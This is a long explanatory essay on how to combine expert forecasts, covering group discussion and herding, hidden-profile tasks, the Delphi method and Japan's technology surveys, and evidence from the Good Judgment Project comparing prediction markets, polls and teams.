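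Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' agreed answers with those that seven simple rules would have given, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The groups' answers were more accurate than those from any of the rules. The laboratory students later rated sharing arguments and reasoning highest among the ways they had reached agreement. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the groups outperforming the rules.

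The benefit depended on averaging across several groups, though. A single group's agreed answer was not statistically significantly better than the average of its five members' first answers. After discussion, answers within each group were closer together, but the groups were further apart from each other. Averaging across groups cancelled some of that divergence. An organisation that puts all its experts in one room therefore gives up much of the benefit that the Buenos Aires experiment found.

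On average, the final private answers gave even better estimates than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied with the question. They were also more useful when taken from people in different groups. The average of five people's final answers, each from a separate group, beat the average of everybody's first answers, though those five had talked with 20 others. A panel of 20 could copy this by splitting into four groups, letting each discuss the question, and averaging the private estimates that members make afterwards. The evidence for doing so comes from only four discussed questions, all with answers that someone could look up.

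### Evidence that only one person has

Discussion can help most when group members hold different evidence, but groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts all members share point to the wrong answer and the facts that would correct it are scattered among them. In the first such experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, groups of students chose among candidates for student president.

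Suppose four panelists must decide which of two AI systems is more dangerous. System A has four warning signs and system B has two, all equally serious. Every panelist knows both of B's signs, but each knows only one of A's, and no two know the same one. Each panelist counts two signs for B and one for A, and so chooses B. If they vote independently, the result is unanimous but wrong, and no method of pooling the votes can correct it.

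Discussion could correct this, but it is unlikely to if people simply say what comes to mind. Suppose each panelist has a 30% chance of mentioning any given sign they know. All four know each of B's signs, so the chance that somebody mentions a given one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The chance is only 30% for each of A's signs, because only one panelist knows it. A panelist must hear at least two new signs about A before A looks worse than B, which has a 22% chance of happening. If a facilitator asks each person for facts that the others may not have, and this raises the chance of mentioning a known sign from 30% to 80%, that 22% becomes 90%.

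Experiments show that groups often fail at this. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. They were comparing these groups with fully informed ones, not with the average of members' independent answers. A hidden profile is designed to make most members' private answers wrong, so even a poor discussion could do little worse than that average. Nobody knows how often real panels on AI face this kind of problem.

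Markets are a possible alternative to group discussion. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compares the two on hidden profiles, and its title warns against relying on groups. In principle, a market gives people a reason to use private facts they would not share in a meeting, because they can profit from those facts without explaining them. That could matter if, say, a panelist works for an AI company and has competing loyalties. But a market wouldn't help the four panelists above much. They would all start by betting on B, and a price that favours B would give them no reason to reconsider. Someone would still have to reveal the scattered facts, or at least trade on each of them separately.

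### What separates useful discussion from herding

Pilgrim and Becker derive a general rule mathematically. A group's average improves if influence goes mainly to people who are close to the truth, and gets worse if it goes mainly to people who are close to the middle of the group. The improvement can be lost if the people close to the truth get too much influence. In the earlier example, giving more weight to the expert who said 9 helps at first, but if everyone adopts 9, the group is off by 1, as it was with the plain average. Pilgrim and Becker could not check the rule against their six datasets, because the data did not record who had influenced whom.

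The experiments do suggest some conditions that make the good outcome more likely:

- Members write down their own estimates before they learn anyone else's.
- They have different evidence, and the facilitator gets them to say what it is.
- Those who know more are more confident, or at least more reluctant to change their answers.
- No one person's view reaches everybody while the others go unheard.
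- Several small groups work separately, and the organisers average private estimates made after the discussion.

Any organiser can arrange the first and last through procedure. Organisers have little control over the third, which depends on how well people can judge their own knowledge. If it isn't met, a lively discussion can spread the most confident participant's errors.

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) varied task difficulty and group size in an online experiment with 699 people. People conformed more on harder tasks and copied more in larger groups, so herding became likely when a large group faced an uncertain task. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions from "tricky" ones, which people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. In its laboratory test of a Delphi-like exchange, the group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how tricky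 the question was. Much of the learning came from participants who said at the start that they were undecided, so a panel should let its members answer "I don't know" instead of requiring a number.

Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from differences in participants' first estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces earlier experimental results with a mathematical model and concludes that influence is neither good nor bad in general. Its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the first estimates are. This makes it hard to choose a method in advance, because nobody knows how accurate the first estimates are until the answer is known.

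### Questions with no feedback

Estimates in Becker's networks improved because people with better answers held on to them. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar have some sense of how good they are at it, because they have counted things before. Nobody has been able to check their forecasts against a run of AI catastrophes, and many questions about AI risk will not be resolved for decades, if ever. An expert may hold firm on a 20% risk of extinction, or on a 0.1% risk, because of good evidence, temperament or years of defending that view in public. The experiments give no reason to expect experts who hold firm because of temperament or their public record to be more accurate.

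Some remedies that work in the laboratory also can't be used for forecasts of AI risk. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes a guessing study in which seeing other people's guesses made a crowd less accurate, while seeing the best guess so far restored its accuracy. Only an experimenter who already knows the answer can pick out the best guess. A facilitator who presents one forecast of extinction risk as the best available would be giving one person central influence over the group without knowing whether that influence will make the group more or less accurate.

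Participants in these experiments also had different incentives from AI researchers at a workshop. Lorenz and colleagues paid students for accuracy, kept them anonymous, and left out group pressure and authority. They expected herding to be stronger on matters without a settled answer. AI researchers at a workshop may be one another's colleagues, rivals or future employers, and if the question is about 2100, they won't be paid for accuracy during their careers. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily judge whether an answer is right and have no strategic reason to misstate their views.

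Still, discussion can catch misread questions and bring out private evidence even when forecasters get no feedback. An organisation can also test its own panel on questions that resolve within months, such as next year's benchmark scores or the result of a laboratory trial. If it records members' private estimates before and after each discussion, it can score both averages to see whether discussion helped. Success would be only modest evidence that discussion also improves forecasts of distant events. Failure would be more informative, because if discussion makes a panel worse at forecasting things its members know well, the organisation has little reason to trust its effect on their estimates of catastrophe.

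## Experiments and track records for Delphi

Delphi lets a panel exchange information without the social pressure of a meeting. In most experiments, the panel's final answer is better than the average of independent answers, although the evidence is weaker than usually claimed. For more than fifty years, governments have used Delphi to forecast technology, and Japan has checked how many of its forecasts came true.

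### How a Delphi works

Suppose a ministry wants to know when AI will be able to run a chemistry laboratory without human help. In the classical Delphi procedure that Rowe and Wright describe, the first round is open-ended, and the facilitator combines the replies into a questionnaire. Each panelist answers it privately, in this case with a year. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and may ask panelists outside that range for their reasons. The whole panel sees these reasons, without names, before answering again.

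Anonymity stops a famous panelist's answer from carrying extra weight and lets people change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback summarizes everyone's answers, including those of people who would say little in a meeting. Statistical aggregation averages the answers at the end, so the panel never has to agree.

The facilitator should stop holding rounds when the answers are stable, meaning that another round would hardly change them. A panel can be stable without agreeing. Suppose six panelists answer 2029, 2030, 2030, 2041, 2042 and 2045, and then give the same answers in the next round. The median falls between 2035 and 2036, more than five years from any panelist's forecast, so the facilitator should report that the panel has split into two camps. Rowe and Wright say it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to force a consensus if panelists have fundamental reasons for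 their different forecasts.

Organisers often have no clear rule for when to stop a Delphi. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) call the criteria for stopping "often subjective" in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*. They tried out simple measures of agreement and stability on a three-round Delphi with 12 participants. Many organisers also shorten the procedure by writing the questions themselves, holding two or three rounds, and sending participants averages without reasons.

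### What the vote counts leave out

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and again in 2001. Delphi beat the average of independent estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one. The 1999 review also lists two ties with meetings, while the summary of the 2001 review lists one. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) leaves out two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduces Delphi's record against meetings to three wins and one loss.

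Delphi did better in 12 of the 14 studies. If it made no difference, the chance of its doing better in at least 12 would be about 0.6%. But only five of the 12 found a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In five more, Delphi did better on most comparisons or by a margin that could be due to chance. The remaining two found a benefit only under some conditions. In one of them, by Parenté and colleagues, panelists got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

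If we count only the five clear wins against the two losses, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is 23%. This is a harsh way to count, because it drops the seven qualified wins and keeps both losses, but it shows how much the case for Delphi depends on those seven.

A vote count also ignores the size of the improvement, which Rowe and Wright warn isn't always large and may not be worth the time and expense. Even when Delphi does better, the result doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Sniezek (1989), in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, had working teams forecast sales. Delphi beat the average of their earlier individual forecasts, but the improvement was greatest in the first round, so it can't be credited to the later rounds.

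The experiments also differ from the Delphis that governments commission. Many used students as panelists, asked almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, and gave feedback without reasons. *Delphi* (1991), an earlier review by Rowe, Wright and Bolger, pointed out the gap between laboratory versions and the original idea. Rowe and Wright argue that such experiments test a weak form of Delphi and that a full one might do better. This is plausible, but nobody has run enough experiments with real experts to know.

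### Averages and reasons

To test whether feedback helps, experimenters need a control group that answers again without seeing any feedback. Boje and Murnighan (1982) and Parenté and colleagues (1984) ran such comparisons, and Rowe and Wright conclude from them that feedback was either unnecessary or harmful. But in most Delphi experiments, the feedback consisted only of means or medians, without the evidence behind them.

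Rowe and Wright tested the effect of sharing reasons separately from that of sharing averages in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Participants forecast economic and political events and then revised their forecasts. Before revising, some saw average forecasts, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some received no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, though apparently by different processes. Many of the results favoring Delphi in the vote count compare a panel's last round with its first, so they may include some improvement that people would have made just by thinking again.

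Accuracy rose most among the participants who saw other people's reasons. They were less likely than the others to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Participants who saw averages or no feedback made larger changes, which did not tend to be towards the truth. An organiser who judges feedback by how many people change their forecasts would therefore choose the wrong kind. Rowe and Wright recommend sharing both the average and everyone's reasons, because people with similar forecasts may have different reasons for them.

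Delphi's successes may have the same explanation as those of Becker's online networks: people with worse answers move towards the average while those with better ones keep theirs. In the example of the three experts who said 4, 9 and 20 when the truth was 10, each learns that the median is 9. If the expert who said 9 doesn't move and the other two move halfway towards it, the answers become 6.5, 9 and 14.5, and their mean improves from 11 to 10. But if the expert who said 20 doesn't move either, the answers become 6.5, 9 and 20, and the mean worsens to 11.8. The answers end up closer together in both cases.

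Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment supports this explanation, because the panelists with more accurate first forecasts changed them less. Confidence is a less reliable predictor of how much panelists change their answers. One earlier study found that confident panelists changed theirs less, but Rowe and Wright did not find this.

### Who answers, and who drops out

Delphi seems to work better when panelists know the subject. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow (1971), staff from a computing company and naval personnel answered factual questions in separate panels. Their accuracy rose over the rounds on questions in their own field and fell on questions outside it. Many AI risk questions cover several fields, so a single panel may improve on some parts of a questionnaire and get worse on others. Organisers can let people skip topics, as in Japan's 2014 technology survey, which did not show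 a topic's questions to anyone who reported knowing nothing about it.

Picking out the best experts within a panel is harder. Some studies found that people who rated their own expertise highly were more accurate, while others found no relationship. Rowe and Wright therefore advise giving every panelist equal weight and recruiting five to 20 people with varied knowledge. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear effect of panel size. The AI Delphi with 272 experts was far larger, and the extra people may have added little accuracy if the panelists' errors were correlated.

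There is little evidence on how many rounds work best. One study found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, while another found that they improved up to the third and then got worse. Rowe and Wright suggest three, partly because panelists tend to drop out after each round. Suppose five panelists put a risk at 10% and five put it at 30%. If three of those who said 30% don't return, the average falls from 20% to about 16% without anyone changing their mind.

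Dropout can make it hard to tell whether experts changed their minds between Delphi rounds. In Japan's 2014 survey, 4,309 experts answered the first questionnaire but only 1,933 answered the second (Yokoo and Koshiba 2016, *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*). Yokoo and Koshiba found that the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left generally differed more than the overall results of the two rounds did. Organisers should therefore measure changes of mind using only the answers of people who completed both rounds.

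### Delphi and the nominal group technique

In the nominal group technique, also called estimate-talk-estimate, panelists talk instead of exchanging written feedback, but talking can give more influence to those who speak well.

The experiments don't settle whether Delphi or nominal groups are more accurate. In Rowe and Wright's review, nominal groups did better in two studies, Delphi did better in one, and three found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi because it costs less and panelists don't have to meet.

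Graefe and Armstrong later compared Delphi, nominal groups, ordinary meetings and prediction markets. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each method. Every group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, and could earn money for accuracy. Overall, the four methods did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Delphi was as accurate as meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than the average of participants' independent estimates, while nominal groups and markets improved little on that average.

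This is modest support for Delphi. The students were unlikely to have specific knowledge about the questions, so conversation had less to add than it might among experts. They preferred talking in person to exchanging messages by computer, which could matter to an organisation that needs its staff to accept the result. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, found that markets and Delphi did equally well in a separate field experiment on long-term forecasting problems.

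### Sackman's critique

The best-known attack on Delphi came from Sackman (1975), a researcher at RAND, where the method began. His *Delphi Critique* examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He complained that organisers had no repeatable way of choosing experts, asked vague questions, and accepted snap judgments on complex issues. He argued that experts' answers were usually indistinguishable from laypeople's. He called the panels' agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and urged governments and companies to drop Delphi until someone had validated it.

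That same year, Joseph Coates, a technology forecaster, replied that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to deliberate about complex issues, not to collect data. That defence may be enough for a ministry that wants to find out what it has overlooked, but it doesn't help one that needs a probability, because defending Delphi this way means giving up the claim that the panel's number is especially accurate.

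Another reply is that Sackman was mostly describing bad Delphis. Rowe and Wright report that other critics also blamed sloppy execution, and a vague question would spoil any survey. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with other methods, and he acknowledged that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable. Later experiments showed that Delphi can beat the average of independent estimates on questions with known answers, which addresses part of his case but not his complaint about forecasts that nobody checks.

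His warning about suggestion also still applies. He illustrated false consensus with an effect that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied in the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who hear one another's estimates of the movement gradually settle on a similar distance. Their agreement can't show accuracy, because the light never moves.

Something similar may happen in a real Delphi. Japan's 2014 survey collected experts' predictions of when each of 932 technologies would arrive, in two rounds held in September and October. Yokoo and Koshiba studied the people who answered both rounds. The range containing the middle half of their dates narrowed for 40 to 50% of the topics, although more than 80% of individual answers stayed the same. People who had given very late dates often chose earlier ones, and many who had given early dates chose later ones. Little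 could have happened in most of these fields within a month, so the panel's own answers were probably the main new information. Anyone who saw only the October results would have thought the experts had been more certain from the start.

This convergence can also hide a good minority forecast. Months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, a response to an earlier Japanese survey suggested that they might arrive soon, but the combined result did not show this. To keep such views visible, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) based its main analysis of the 2014 survey on the first round. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to change their opinions appropriately in a varied group that protects minority views. Organisers who publish a final range should also publish the first-round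 range beside it.

### Japan's technology forecasts

Japan has run a national technology Delphi about every five years since 1971. Experts estimate when each of several hundred developments will happen, looking about 30 years ahead. NISTEP's call for responses to the twelfth survey (2024) lists about 836 topics with a horizon of 2055.

About 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the time of the ninth, as Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* The word "partly" matters a great deal here. The Institute for Future Engineering, in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

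| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall in full realisation could have happened without the experts getting worse. Later surveys had more topics about technologies coming into widespread use, which depends on social conditions and is harder to judge. Some topics also weren't due yet when the forecasts were checked.

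The judges for the ninth survey's check were the twelve expert panels that NISTEP had set up to run that survey. They had a reason to be generous, since they were using the same method themselves. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) describes a newer check with a more careful procedure. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news articles, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and asked people with foresight experience to make the final decisions. The check covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true fully or partly.

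Neither figure shows how accurate the dates were. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when something was realised. If we treat each median date as a 50% forecast, about half the topics should have been realised by their dates. A panel could be far too optimistic by that standard and still reach 70% after a few more decades.

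Topics repeated in later surveys show that some developments took much longer than forecast. In 1977, experts expected practical ways to prevent the spread of cancer to exist by 1993. In 1992, they expected them by 2007 or 2011, depending on which group answered, and in the ninth survey the forecast date for general clinical use was 2032. Such examples exaggerate the typical delay, because there was no reason to repeat topics that had come true on time. Some developments also came early. In each survey, between 20 and 30% of the topics forecast for after the 20-year check had at least partly come true by the time of the check.

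Sudden breakthroughs caused larger errors. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey had predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo considers Delphi generally unsuited to predicting such breakthroughs, which is a serious weakness for anyone who expects AI to progress in sudden jumps.

The wording of the topics adds to the uncertainty. The fifth survey asked when someone would develop AI that mimics the brain's thought process, and the experts said 2017. In 2009 the judges decided that this had already partly happened, so Yokoo lists it among the technologies that arrived more than five years early. Other judges could easily have decided that it hadn't happened at all.

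Japan's record also doesn't show whether Delphi beat the independent average, because the checks did not score the first and last rounds separately. Researchers could now do this for the 2014 survey, because Yokoo and Koshiba published the results of both rounds. Of the 931 topics with usable dates, 865 had a first-round median forecast that the technology would work somewhere in the world by 2025. Researchers could check which of these technologies have arrived and compare the actual dates with the forecasts from each round, using only people who answered both. This would test Delphi on experts making real forecasts, on a far larger scale than the laboratory studies.

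## Forecasting tournaments that compared markets, polls and teams

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market. The tournament's questions resolved within months, unlike those in Japan's Delphi surveys, so the researchers could score every method on the same events.

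### How trading produces a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In a continuous double auction, traders buy from and sell to one another. The highest offer to buy is 55 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 60 cents. Maya thinks the event has a 70% chance, so the contract is worth 70 cents to her, and she buys at 60. That trade puts the market's probability at 60%. If she keeps buying, she uses up the lowest offers and the price rises, until people who think it is too high start selling to her.

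People who trade more have more influence on the resulting price, so it is not an average of the traders' beliefs. In one Good Judgment market with 535 traders, the ten most active placed about a third of the orders (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019, *Are markets more accurate than polls?*). This unequal influence can be an advantage, since traders who are often right earn more and can place larger bets later.

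A double auction works badly when few people trade. If the best offer to buy is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 80, nobody trades, and the last price may be weeks old. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a computer program is always willing to trade. It sets the price of a "yes" share by a formula:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

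Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares the program has sold, and b is a number the organiser chooses. Before anyone trades, the price is 50 cents.

Let b be 100, and suppose Maya buys 50 "yes" shares. The price rises to e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1), or about 62 cents. Because it rises as she buys, her total cost is the sum of all the prices along the way:

100 × ln((e^0.5 + 1)/2) = $28.1

She has paid about 56 cents a share. If the event happens, she receives $50 and makes $21.9, and if it doesn't, she loses her $28.1. Since she believes the chance is 70%, she should keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes about 85 shares in all. If she has enough money and doesn't mind the risk, the price will then match her estimate, even if nobody else is trading.

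The rule is named after the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score that uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Maya's profit of $21.9 equals 100 × ln(0.622/0.5), which is the improvement in that score from moving the forecast from 50% to 62.2%. The program in effect pays traders for improving on the previous forecast and charges them for making it worse. The organiser must cover any losses, but with a starting price of 50 cents these cannot exceed b × ln 2, or about $69 here. A larger b raises that limit and makes each trade move the price less. At b = 250, the value the Good Judgment Project used, Maya's 50 shares would have moved the price only to 55%.

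### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the project's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Some received about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share articles and criticise one another's reasoning. Team members still submitted their own forecasts.

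The project used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the average scores of individual forecasters in the first year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |

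Training and teamwork both improved forecasts in the first year and again in the second. Forecasters gained more from working in teams than from only seeing other people's forecasts, much as Delphi panelists gained more from reasons than from averages. But team members had also been taught to explain their forecasts, criticise constructively and insist on good evidence, so some of the gain may have come from this instruction, and a team without it might do worse.

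Teamwork improved forecasters' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones in both years, and their calibration in the second year. It did not make them more overconfident overall. Training improved both skills in both years. Overconfidence was worst in forecasts of 100%. Those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people not updating their forecasts.

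After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12. In the middle weeks of the second year, these superforecasters scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for ordinary teams with training. Their lead did not shrink, which suggests they had not merely been lucky. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The project had no comparison group of equally successful people who went on working alone, so the result combines the effects of selection, good teammates and hard work.

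A single question provides little evidence about how well a forecasting method works. In September 2011, the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such an event, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have received about the same scores, and 15% may still have been a sensible forecast.

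Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". This is right for individual forecasters, but the usual argument for independence is about the group's average, and testing that argument requires combined forecasts.

### Markets against polls

Pavel Atanasov and other members of the project compared a prediction market with prediction polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a double-auction market or to answer polls, alone or in teams. Over two seasons, they collected forecasts on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers combined the forecasts with a formula that favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with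 good records and recalibrated the result.

Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls had 10 to 20% less error than the market. Superforecasters don't account for the difference, because the researchers had removed them from the comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. It also reports that, with the formula, team polls were the most accurate method, ahead of polls of people working alone. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the individual scores are, because it concerns the forecast an organisation would use.

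The market's win over the simple mean is harder to interpret. Dana and colleagues asked traders to state their own probability each time they placed an order, and then compared several ways of combining these beliefs with the market price on 113 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
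| The same, also extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Dropping old forecasts removed 0.034 of the market's 0.056 lead over the simple average. In a tournament where questions stay open for months, the simple average includes estimates that people made long ago and never revised, while the price reflects the latest trade. A panel whose members all answer in the same week doesn't have this problem, so a market's lead over such a panel's average would probably be smaller than in the tournament. These traders had also seen the market price before stating their beliefs, so even the estimates in the simple average were not independent.

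The full formula's lead over the price was small enough to be due to chance. But averaging the two gave forecasts that were significantly better than the price alone, and better on 85% of the questions. Asking traders for a number brought out information that was missing from the price, even though in theory the price should have reflected everything they knew, since they could profit from trading on it.

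Prices did worst when a question had a long time left to run. In the first half of a question's life they scored 0.271, against 0.232 for the weighted beliefs (lower is better), but in the second half they were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Prices also did relatively badly when the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell was wide, a sign that few people wanted to trade.

An automated market maker should help when trading is thin, and Atanasov and colleagues found that it did. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either a market with an automated market maker or a double auction, and ran the two side by side on 147 questions. The automated market scored 0.211 and the double auction 0.245, where lower is better. The double auction did worse mostly early in a question's run and on questions with fewer than about 100 traders, although the evidence on trader numbers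 is a weak correlation that the experiment was not designed to test. The polls that won in 2017 therefore beat the double auction, the weaker of the two kinds of market.

### Small elite crowds

In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared automated markets with team polls again, this time for both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. All the groups forecast the same 136 questions:

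| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, weighted formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Choosing better forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, three times as much as choosing polls over markets. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant, so the two methods effectively tied. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned, and most of those who could choose stayed with the team polls they already knew, which may have helped the polls a little.

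For an organisation without a statistician, the last row may be the most useful. The plain average of superforecasters' latest forecasts did better than the weighted formula did with three times as many ordinary forecasters. Averaging only two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, still gave a typical score of 0.176. This shows that good forecasters' predictions need little mathematical processing, but these people had talked to their teammates, so it doesn't show that an average of independent forecasts would have done as well.

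Finding the best forecasters takes much longer. The project identified its top 2% from thousands of people who answered large numbers of questions over a season of about nine months. Its formula for weighting forecasters relied on the same kind of record, and gave the most accurate person in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median one. Polls are somewhat better than markets for building such records. The correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's ranking for the season. But the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters once both had joined superforecaster teams.

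The project's markets used play money and had hundreds of traders. Atanasov acknowledges in Scientific American that markets with thousands of traders and real money at stake might do better. There is little neutral evidence on this. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, reports in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that superforecasters scored 0.135 when predicting central banks' decisions, compared with 0.159 for Polymarket, a real-money market.

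### What teamwork changed

A team might improve a forecast by correcting a shared mistake, bringing in new facts, or making its members less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these effects. They illustrate the three terms with a forecast of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Without any clues, the best forecast is 25%, which scores 0.375 on average on the 0 to 2 scale.

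Information is a clue that bears on the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss puts the chance of two heads at 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and the average score improves to 0.25. Bias is a consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% and scores about 0.40. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also switches between 50% and 0%, but scores 0.50, which is worse than someone who sees no toss and always says 25%.

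Averaging forecasts removes most of the noise if the forecasters' random errors are unrelated, but not if they all make the same random error. It does not reduce a bias they share.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament and found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. In an early account of the results, quoted by Commoncog, Satopää says that only teamwork reduced bias, while teamwork and selection both added information. *Forecasting Accuracy*, Entropic Thoughts' summary of the published paper, adds that teams gained information mainly on forecasts made close to the outcome and reduced bias mainly on those made further ahead.

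These findings help to explain why teamwork can improve individual forecasts more than it improves their average. In a second paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Teamwork that makes individual forecasts less noisy therefore removes noise that averaging would have removed anyway.

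Take again the 20 judges who share a bias of 5 units and have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how different kinds of discussion would change their expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance from noise:

| | One person | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 125 | 30 |
| Noise variance halved | 75 | 27.5 |
| Noise variance halved, but noise now correlated at 0.3 | 75 | 42 |
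| Shared bias cut from 5 to 3 | 109 | 14 |

In the second row, each member improves by 40% but the average improves by only 8%. In the third, each member improves just as much but the average gets worse, which is the effect of herding. The discussion in the last row improves individual forecasts the least and the average the most. An organisation that wants a good combined forecast should therefore use discussion to look for shared mistakes and missing facts, and can then average the forecasts without settling the members' remaining disagreements.

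Satopää and colleagues expected teams to have mixed effects because conversation can bring people closer to the truth, but conformity can add bias and noise. They thought only the most skilfully run teams, mostly those of superforecasters, would avoid that bias and noise. They also found that markets reduce bias and noise and draw out information, so a market can in principle do more than average its traders' forecasts, even if the traders never speak.

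### Forecasting which studies would replicate

The cleanest comparison between a market and an independent average comes from outside the tournament. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers predicted whether 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences would hold up when someone repeated the study. Participants first gave their own probabilities in a survey, then traded with an automated market maker for about two weeks, using tokens they could exchange for money. The analysis included only people who did both, so the market and the survey average came from the same people.

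If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting success, the market correctly predicted 75 of the 103 findings (73%) and the survey average correctly predicted 68 (66%). That lead could easily be due to chance. The market's lead was clearer on the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for the market and 0.423 for the survey.

That second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration, and the market's forecasts were more extreme than the survey's. Gordon and colleagues also replaced the survey's average with the share of respondents who thought success more likely than not, which gives more extreme numbers. This reduced the survey's gap to 0.39, almost the same as the market's, without any trading. Comparing Brier scores would be a fairer test of whether trading added anything.

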